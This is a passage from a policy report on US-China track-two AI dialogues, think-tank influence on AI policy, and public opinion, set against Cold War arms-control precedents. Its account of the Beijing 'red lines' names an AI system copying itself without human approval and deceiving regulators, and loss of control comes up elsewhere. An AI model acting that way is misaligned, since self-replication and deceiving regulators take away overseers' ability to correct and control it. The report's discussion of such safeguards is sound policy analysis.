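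It is much less clear what those converts told Soviet leaders, because few records of their advice are available. Evangelista quotes a September 1972 draft memorandum for the Soviet Academy of Sciences that credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the ABM Treaty. But the memorandum comes from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant who had reason to think well of the conferences.

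Other explanations could account for the Soviet decision to sign the treaty. Soviet leaders were hearing the same argument from American officials. They wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with Washington, and the arms race was expensive. The Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in nuclear weapons, which made equal limits easier to accept. Most damaging to Evangelista's account, their own engineers may have told them that the shield would not work. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology. If they had given up on it, they would probably have signed whatever the Pugwash scientists said. Rani's estimate therefore implies at most an even chance that Pugwash was decisive.

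The case is also less encouraging for AI than its fame suggests. American scientists had worked out the argument before they took it to Pugwash, so the conferences only spread the idea. The Soviet leaders who accepted it had other reasons to want a treaty, and may have been giving up something they no longer valued, much as Nixon did with germ weapons. By contrast, few people in Washington or Beijing think that advanced AI will not work. Rani also doubts that the treaty did much to slow the arms race, since the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972. Pugwash is also another case that researchers chose because it seems to have succeeded.

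### The seismic stations of 1986

In the 1980s Soviet and American scientists moved from discussing verification to trying it themselves. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests because of a dispute over inspectors. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but President Reagan was not interested. That autumn, at a Copenhagen conference for the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions.

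*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is an account by three participants. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, suggested joint seismic stations around the main Soviet and American test sites. Velikhov, a close adviser to Gorbachev, obtained government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began installing three stations. The council chairman's connections in the Reagan administration helped the Americans get permission to export the instruments.

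In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop American nuclear tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues write that the Soviet display of openness had a "dramatic impact" on the House. The Senate was slower, and a moratorium became law only in October 1992. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, and its collapse may have done more to end American testing than the seismometers. The project's clearer achievement was showing within months that Moscow would accept foreign instruments near a nuclear test site, which discussion alone could not have proved. An AI equivalent might be a joint trial in which each side's engineers check what a data centre is doing without learning how its models work.

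### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, have held talks on AI and national security since October 2019. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026). Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded the talks. Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who doubts that there is a single AI race, has led the American delegation. Nearly 40 people attended the Munich round in February 2025. CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025) lists among them former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force, and a policy director from Anthropic.

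Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) is the transcript of a public event at which several participants explained their methods. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on subjects such as how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos on failure were among the most useful. If each country believes that the other is ignorant of the dangers and will rush ahead, it has an excuse to cut corners too, and the memos weakened that excuse. Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation requires this sort of common knowledge. But that knowledge would have to spread well beyond the people who read the memos to affect what either government does.

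Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, another think tank, wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident that could have been either country's fault. Participants later played out some of these scenarios in mixed teams. Each delegation could also see from the choice of scenarios which dangers worried the other.

The two sides have also compiled a glossary that compares Chinese and American definitions instead of forcing a compromise. In Munich they proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, had the impression that his Chinese colleagues were more sceptical about when artificial general intelligence would arrive, or whether it would. People who doubt that such systems are coming have little reason to support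 limits on them.

The dialogue's best claim to official influence concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the participants agreed humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle when they met in Peru that November. The timing is consistent with the dialogue having influenced them, and Kahl said the group was proud of the result.

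However, the United States had already committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, when Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon. The participants in the dialogue may therefore have got the principle from the American government. They could still have made it more acceptable in Beijing, but showing that would take a Chinese official's testimony or an internal document. The statement was also fairly easy to make, because neither government was known to want a machine to decide on nuclear war. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, now suggests extending it to other powerful weapons, beginning with track-two talks on which ones. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

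Some evidence also counts against the dialogue's influence. Its members had worked quietly for years, partly to prepare for official talks. Yet Hass described the governments' first official meeting on AI, in May 2024, as "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The officials who prepared the meeting had either learned little from the unofficial talks or not used what they had learned.

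### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists play a much larger part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Four of them started the series in October 2023: Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. A non-profit, the Safe AI Forum, organises the meetings. Each one ends with a public statement, so outsiders can follow what the group has asked for:

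- **Near Oxford, 2023:** The scientists called for coordinated global action on AI risks.
- **Beijing, 2024:** They proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and deceiving regulators.
- **Venice, 2024:** They called AI safety a global public good. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* described this as the group's most substantive consensus so far, though the magazine's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, had hosted the meeting.
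- **Shanghai, 2025:** They asked governments and researchers to make sure that AI stays under human control, as Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* reported.
- **London, 2026:** They urged states to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse.

According to Tsinghua University's summary, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the London statement predicts that people with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The statement still mentions loss of control, but as a later challenge, and treats the current problems with hacking as a warning of it.

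This emphasis may be good tactics. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far with Chinese regulators, while proposals to guard against hackers and terrorists have better prospects. But stronger safeguards against misuse would not slow development. In the first dialogue, Russell had gone much further and called for restraint on development itself. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes him as saying that if developers cannot demonstrate that their approach is safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems".

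The group has some access to Chinese officials. On 24 July 2025, the week of the Shanghai dialogue, the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton and other guests of a large AI conference, TMTPost reported. Yao and Fu Ying also spoke in Paris in February 2025 about China's new counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. People from both dialogues therefore help present China's safety work abroad, whatever their influence at home.

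Official use of the statements is harder to document. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, writes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that the early statements informed later official negotiations. To confirm this, a researcher would need a negotiator who remembers using them or a draft that borrows from them. A resemblance between the statements and official texts would not be enough, because China and the United States had already signed the Bletchley Park declaration on AI risks in November 2023, only days after the first dialogue.

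These two series are part of a larger effort. Concordia AI counts 12 track-two dialogues on AI between China and the West. In one of them, American and Chinese experts with close government ties met in Thailand in May 2024 (DefenseScoop, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). Having so many dialogues means a lot of contact, but it also makes each one less special than Pugwash was in 1957. Evangelista similarly notes that American and Chinese scientists have many more ways to meet than their Cold War predecessors did.

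### Why former officials expect less

In September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, published a small survey on what official US-China talks on AI safety could achieve. He questioned seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in track-two or AI safety work. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks.

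Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the track-two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and saw the issues as more urgent. The former officials thought cooperation was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement, and using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, which both countries rely on. Neither would require anyone to slow AI development. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were nuclear risk and three that concerned keeping weapons and dangerous biology from people who might misuse them.

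The former officials' pessimism has precedents, and Kimmel cites three. In 2015 Xi promised that his government would not steal trade secrets by hacking, but the agreement was short-lived and neither side could enforce it. China suspended several military and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. In each case technical experts might have found plenty to agree on, but a political quarrel or the lack of any means of enforcement got in the way.

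Members of the other group see different evidence. They meet Chinese experts who have chosen to discuss AI risks and keep coming back. They also read what each country says about these risks, which can look promising. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major type of risk except privacy. Kimmel took some of his topics from this paper. But a document shows what a government is willing to say at home, while the former officials were judging what it would do in a negotiation with a rival. The paper's lead author also works for the Safe AI Forum.

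The survey's exact results are not reliable. If one of the seven officials had changed a score by two points, the group's average would have moved by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale, perhaps enough to move a topic across the midpoint. Kimmel found the participants through his own professional contacts and, for the track-two group, through referrals as well, so they may think more alike than their colleagues do. None of the seven officials was Chinese. Participants may also have interpreted "meaningful progress" differently, as anything from a second meeting to a treaty. The difference between the groups across nearly all the topics is more informative than the ranking of any single topic, although a sample of 13 people is too small to show how large that difference is in general.

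### Objections and remedies

Some critics think the wrong people attend. According to China-US Focus, most participants in recent track-two talks on AI have been foreign-policy and military specialists, with few scientists or people from industry. The International Dialogues are an exception, and the Munich round included someone from Anthropic. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, recommends inviting mainly people with a technical background. But Rani found that Pugwash depended on high-level connections, which many excellent engineers lack. Organisers may need both technical experts and well-connected people, and enough meetings for them to learn from each other.

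Another worry is that participants will give away secrets. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* distinguishes spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems from revealing how capable a country's systems already are. It lists subjects that should be fairly safe, such as how companies assess risks before release, which red lines to set, and how to detect when a system is behaving dangerously. Guest and colleagues suggest banning technical specifics and choosing people who will respect the ban. These rules would be hard to apply to one of the two topics Kimmel's officials thought most feasible, because anyone who discusses how well a new model finds security holes is also describing how well it could help an attacker.

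Guest and colleagues warn that talks can also backfire, because participants may go home more impressed by what AI can do than worried about it, and urge their own governments to move faster. They therefore advise organisers to avoid military uses of AI, where people tend to assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. The talks between Brookings and Tsinghua have covered military uses, and their clearest point of agreement was on a military question. The advice may suit a meeting of computer scientists better than one that includes retired defence officials.

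Some hawks in Washington object that talks become a substitute for action. Kimmel reports their view that China gains from long negotiations that change nothing, and adds that both governments may like to look responsible without giving anything up. He is describing official talks, but a government could use unofficial ones in the same way. Edelman defends unofficial talks on the grounds that busy officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies and need someone else to do that work. This is convincing only if somebody in government uses the results. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no single American institution is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or discussing the risks with China, and Beijing has a similar problem. Participants with a good proposal may therefore not know whom to give it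 to.

Organisers can at least publish what participants agreed, so that others can check later whether anything came of it. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), issued in October, contains the joint recommendations of a dialogue on the digital economy, which covers AI and semiconductors, and names the delegates. But people speak less freely when they expect publicity. Brookings and Tsinghua published nothing for the first few years of their dialogue. Guest and colleagues propose a compromise in which organisers publish a summary without revealing who said what, and perhaps name only some of those present.

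Confidentiality protects Americans whose colleagues might accuse them of helping an adversary, but it protects Chinese participants less, because their own government may be watching. Guest and colleagues expect the Chinese participants to have closer official ties than the Americans and less freedom to speak. Soviet delegates to the Pugwash conferences had similar ties. Their government chose and monitored them, and one was a KGB agent. Those ties were also useful, because a delegation that reports to its government also brings it ideas from the talks. But they make it hard for the other side to tell whether a delegate is giving a personal opinion or following instructions.

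Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people from other countries, so that the meeting feels less like a contest between two teams, and being open about how little influence each participant has over policy. Meserole puts more weight on dinners and side conversations. He thought it helped greatly that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met in person before the pandemic forced them to talk by video.

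## Think tanks and the argument over an AI race

When American and Chinese experts agree on something in private, it is largely think tanks that take the idea to officials in Washington who can use it. Their staff describe a problem in terms an official can act on, often draft a policy before anyone has asked for it, and sometimes later take government jobs. A think tank can also make an unusual idea respectable, because a cautious official would rather quote a well-known institute than a campaign group. This influence does not favour restraint in particular. Its best-documented effect on American AI policy is the export controls that keep advanced chips out of China.

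### Why officials listen to experts

Peter Haas gave the standard explanation of how expert networks influence governments in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). In his account, members of an epistemic community share values, standards for judging evidence, and beliefs about causes and policy. Officials turn to these experts when they cannot estimate the consequences of their choices, especially when those depend on what other countries do. The experts interpret the problem, which can change what officials think their country's interests are. Members of the network may then get posts in ministries and international bodies, so their influence outlasts any single piece of advice. A government that is convinced may persuade others.

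Haas did not think experts could overrule powerful states. One study in the collection he edited, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only on matters far from the main political disputes. AI is now close to the centre of such disputes. The evidence for the theory is also thin. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had looked only at groups of scientists, usually one case at a time.

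The case closest to AI is nuclear arms control, which Emanuel Adler studied in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). Until the late 1950s, most proposals to limit nuclear weapons aimed at disarmament. Strategists at RAND and scientists and economists around Harvard and MIT proposed instead to make each side's forces safe from surprise attack, so that neither had a reason to strike first. Enemies could both want this and still keep thousands of weapons. Many of these experts worked on the idea at a summer study in Massachusetts in 1960, and Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set it out the next year in *Strategy and Arms Control*.

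John F. Kennedy then brought several members of the group into government, including Jerome Wiesner as his science adviser. In 1961 Congress created an arms control agency, which gave the idea a permanent place in government. According to Adler, the idea spread to the Soviet Union and helped produce the ABM Treaty of 1972. The evidence for the American half of this account is strong, since the books, appointments and dates are public. The Soviet half is open to the same doubts as the claims made for Pugwash.

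An Effective Altruism Forum post about Adler's article takes it as proof that expert communities can greatly influence powerful institutions. The post likens the strategists to the effective altruism movement, whose donors fund much of the research on AI safety. But the strategists were already advising the Pentagon, and their proposal let the United States keep the weapons it thought it needed. They also agreed on what they were trying to prevent, whereas American AI experts disagree about whether the greater danger is China building superintelligence first or anyone building it at all.

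### How the race narrative spread

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a contest at least as important as the space race. The same year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches human abilities across most tasks). He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, but one official later concluded that he was making a sales pitch.

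These episodes come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation into who promoted the race narrative and what they wanted. The policies it supported varied widely:

| Year | Who invoked the race | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Fewer restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
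| 2022 | Biden administration | Limits on selling advanced chips to China |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of a California bill that would have required safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | Nvidia, which designs AI chips | Freedom to sell more chips abroad |

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 2021 commission, and many of its members came from the industry. Defence companies had an interest too. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

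*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls the U.S. export controls of October 2022 a decisive shift because they directly targeted the computing power behind frontier AI. The U.S. government tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024. The controls raised costs for Chinese developers, who responded by building models that needed less computing power.

Biden's officials restricted chip exports because they feared that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant a world running on American technology, so selling chips abroad could count as winning. Officials who believed in a race could therefore reach opposite conclusions about chip exports. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything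 and you can get it done".

The argument has not always been decisive. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill, but he said he did so because it covered only the largest models and ignored how risky their uses were. The argument's effect in Congress is also hard to isolate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. Industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between countries, and several senators then repeated their claim that lightly regulated AI protects American values. But some senators had worried about China for years, so they may not have picked up that concern from the witnesses. By May 2025 both parties were using the language of rivalry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican Ted Cruz saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and Democrat Maria Cantwell saying,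 "we want to win against China."

### Is China racing?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who describes the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

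Transformer gives more detailed evidence. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. Chinese companies that say they want AGI spend far less than their American rivals, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-authored the research behind the Transformer article, so all three works rely partly on him and do not independently confirm one another.

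People who think the rivalry is real point to what China does. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that Chinese companies know they cannot match American capital, talent and chips, so they steal and undermine American AI instead. He cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and a news report that Chinese firms were selling intelligence about American forces in the Iran war. Others can point to the Bank of China's promise of one trillion yuan for the AI industry, or to the Chinese government's advice that leading AI researchers avoid travelling to the United States.

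This evidence supports the view that China is a close and sometimes hostile competitor, but it is much less useful for judging whether Chinese leaders expect a single winner. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence bears directly on that question, but much of it comes from published plans, which would not mention a secret project. Low Chinese spending could also result from American chip controls rather than a lack of ambition. The absence of any move to pool computing power is harder to discount, because a project on that scale would be difficult to hide. China therefore seems to want to lead in AI but not to have organised itself to reach superintelligence first.

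That could change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the race narrative takes hold. Samm Sacks heard a similar concern in Shanghai in July 2025, days after the White House published an AI Action Plan that opens with the claim that the United States is racing for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is only one person's remark, but the official Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay is consistent with it.

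### Money, witnesses and jobs

Some advocates of cooperation think the government listens to the wrong think tanks. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), which China Focus published as a runner-up in its annual essay contest, Yaqi Li says that "security-competition think tanks" with government contracts and defence-related donors dominate American AI policy. Li adds that the people who brief Congress and those who attend dialogues with China form largely separate groups, though he concedes that the groups share some staff. He offers no count of grants, witnesses or appointments to support these claims.

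According to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), leading foreign-policy think tanks received more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. About 40 per cent of think tanks disclose no donors, so the true figures are higher. The Quincy Institute, which generally opposes American military intervention, suggests that this money might explain support for the war with Iran. That is a guess, since donors may choose institutes that already agree with them.

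Yet the largest known donor in this field, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is a foundation worried about global catastrophes. It gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is about $32 million a year for one institute, more than four times what Pentagon contractors were known to have given all the institutes in the Quincy tracker in 2024. It also funded RAND, whose staff also study competition with China, and Li lists the foundation among the supporters of unofficial dialogues. One donor has therefore paid for work in both of the worlds that Li treats as separate.

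Some of the same people also appear in both. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified in the Senate's AI hearings in July 2023, three months before they helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Colin Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon before he led the American side of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. Committees do tend to choose witnesses who suit their subject, so one devoted to the Chinese Communist Party will hear a lot about competition. Li is also right that good work can fail to reach the people who could use it. He says nobody is responsible for passing the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary to the agency that sets American technical standards.

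Li's description fits the Biden administration better than Trump's. Trump drew his main AI advisers from investment firms and technology companies. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. In 2026 the Defense Department announced that it would limit its ties with several Washington think tanks, including the Center for a New American Security, according to InfluenceWatch's profile of the centre. Companies can also lobby the government without going through a think tank. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026) put spending on AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025.

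### The people behind the chip controls

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show how CSET staff came to work in the White House. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior posts there from March 2021 to June 2022. He recruited his former colleague Ben Buchanan under a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the chip controls. Transformer cites *WIRED* reporting that traces the policy to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

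Critics saw a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. In 2024 Senator Cruz wrote to federal agencies about "reasonable concerns" that AI specialists on loan from other organisations were serving those organisations' funders rather than the public. Open Philanthropy also supports the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency.

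Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also noted that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university each month, so donors did not pay for his White House work. Anthropic had not yet released a product when the controls took effect, which makes it hard to see them as a favour to the company. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that ties to a think tank do not prove that its donors dictated anyone's opinions. Still, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Transformer, which criticised the same network, discloses that the foundation is its main funder.

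For advocates of coordinated restraint, the effect of the controls may matter more than the donors' motives. A foundation that wanted to prevent catastrophes helped build the institute whose staff designed the controls. They slowed China but not the United States, and many in Beijing regard them as containment. Someone who thinks an American lead leaves more time for safety work could call this a success, but the controls have given Beijing another reason to distrust proposals for a shared limit.

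### The incident channel, from paper to policy

The incident channel of September 2026 looks like a think-tank success. Christian Ruhl called for one in June 2024 in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. In a post introducing the article, he wrote that it built on earlier hotline research at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Analysts were discussing the idea again by May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*.

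After Trump's visit to Beijing that month, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the policy institute IAPS, recommended a voluntary line between civilian agencies that both sides would test regularly. They defined an incident as a single event in which an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response, so a gradual decline in a model's performance would not qualify. They considered existing lines unsuitable because the two defence ministries need 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, and calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001.

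More proposals appeared just before the official talks in September. Godek and Elmgren suggested regular meetings in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, modelled on an existing forum where the two militaries discuss safety at sea. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for an "AI red phone". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The White House announced the agreement five days later.

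The publications and their dates are documented, but their influence on Bessent is inferred only from the timing and the resemblance. Officials gave a different explanation, telling the *Los Angeles Times* in May that alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model had led both governments to explore reviving talks on an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). One of them said the White House wanted a line like those it already had with China on other subjects, and an official who knew about those lines would not have needed a report to think of another.

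Details are a better test of the researchers' influence than the general idea, because officials are less likely to arrive at them independently. Elmgren and Koh had suggested that the State Department run the American end of the channel, with technical help from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Bessent's Treasury led the talks instead. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If the eventual rules include the researchers' definition of an incident or their choice of agencies, the case for their influence will be much stronger.

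Besides the phone channel, the Center for American Progress had asked the governments to define which threats would require them to slow down, set a date for a working group on pacing, commit to publishing research on controlling AI, and have both presidents issue a statement about loss of control. The September announcements included the channel and another round of general talks in November, but no commitment to pacing. The centre is close to the Democratic Party and probably had little access to Bessent, who had said on 8 September that America could not pause because China would not. He adopted the channel, which did not require either country to build more slowly.

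### Persuasion or ammunition

Carol Weiss, the evaluation scholar who warned about vague theories of change, also studied how governments use research. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), she observed that officials sometimes consult a study to solve a problem, but often cite one to defend a position they already hold. Research can also spread slowly, until people take its ideas for granted and forget where they came from.

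The race narrative has influenced policy in two ways. Companies used it to argue for policies they already wanted, and after several years many officials simply assumed it was true. Think tank research shaped the chip controls more directly, because people who had studied the subject went into government and wrote the policy. Even then, someone in the White House had to want people with those views. The same think tanks were still publishing when Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and their work did not prevent it.

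Funding also affects which experts officials hear. A Quincy Institute brief says think-tank donors' demands can lead to censorship and, more rarely, to research that a donor has bought outright. It also describes a subtler filtering of perspectives, which officials would find hard to notice. A minister who reads five reports with the same conclusion may think five groups of experts agree, when one donor has chosen to fund all five.

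Some writers deliberately tailor their proposals to the people in power. In April 2025 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner published *America First Meets Safety First*. They argued that Trump's taste for deals and his wish to be remembered as a peacemaker might make an AI agreement with China more plausible than most people thought. They wanted Washington to keep competing but reassure Beijing that it would not use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. Each side could check the other's commitments by tracking computing power. The 2026 talks fit their expectation that Trump might negotiate, but there is no public sign that he or his advisers took the idea from them.

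Officials also influence institutes. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment write that one of the questions Washington officials ask them most often is who is winning the AI race. They answer that AI is winning and that neither country is ready for it. Institutes that depend on officials' attention have a reason to give a simpler answer.

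## Public opinion, campaigns and elections

Ignoring voters is riskier for elected leaders than ignoring think tanks, so many advocates of restraint try to win over the public. In the United States, several polls in September 2026 found that most people already wanted AI to develop more slowly. It is less clear how this support could lead to an agreement with China.

Voters can influence policy in three ways. First, politicians who expect an issue to lose them votes change their position, or lose their seats to someone who holds the popular one. Second, public opinion limits what leaders can defend, even when no election is near. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) describes American officials in the 1950s who wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others and complained that public revulsion made this difficult. Third, legislators and allied governments answer to their own voters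 and can press a leader by withholding money, votes or cooperation.

Trump cannot run for president again, so he has reason to fear elections mainly because his party could lose them. China's leaders face no competitive elections, so these approaches work mostly by influencing the governments of the United States and its allies.

### Whether politicians follow the public

Policies often match opinion polls, but this is weak evidence that the public influences policy, because leaders may have shaped the opinion themselves. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) avoided this problem by running an experiment, reported in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*. They described a military crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and randomly varied what the description said about public opinion. The parliamentarians were more willing to use force when they read that the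 public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied the public.

Tomz and colleagues also asked Israeli and American citizens to choose between parties or candidates with randomly varied features. Security policy affected these choices about as much as economic policy did, and far more than a candidate's race, gender or experience. Voters could therefore change foreign policy both by making incumbents fear defeat and by replacing them. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia reported in 2022 that information about public opinion also influenced British MPs' views on a military deployment to the South China Sea.

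These experiments concern the use of force, which voters notice. A limit on the size of AI training runs would attract much less attention, so politicians might expect to ignore public opinion on it without being punished by voters.

Other political scientists think that politicians mostly shape public opinion, rather than follow it. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people know little about policy and take their positions from politicians they trust. Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) found that Americans' support for wars followed divisions among their politicians more closely than it followed casualties. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested the idea by telling some people that Trump backed a liberal policy and others that he backed the conservative alternative. Many Republicans moved towards whichever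 position they thought was his.

If voters take their views on AI from their party, the polls partly measure opinions they held before the party took a position. Trump spent much of September 2026 arguing against a slowdown, but so far he has not persuaded his voters. Late that month, 54 per cent of Republicans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. They may still adopt his view if he keeps making the argument for longer than a few weeks.

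### The nuclear freeze

The closest precedent for a popular campaign to restrain two rival powers is the nuclear freeze movement. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification on both sides. People could support the proposal without technical knowledge of nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York's Central Park. That November, voters approved freeze measures in eight of the nine states that had them on the ballot.

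The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The resolution was not binding, and an amendment would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set period. Later that month the House also voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October.

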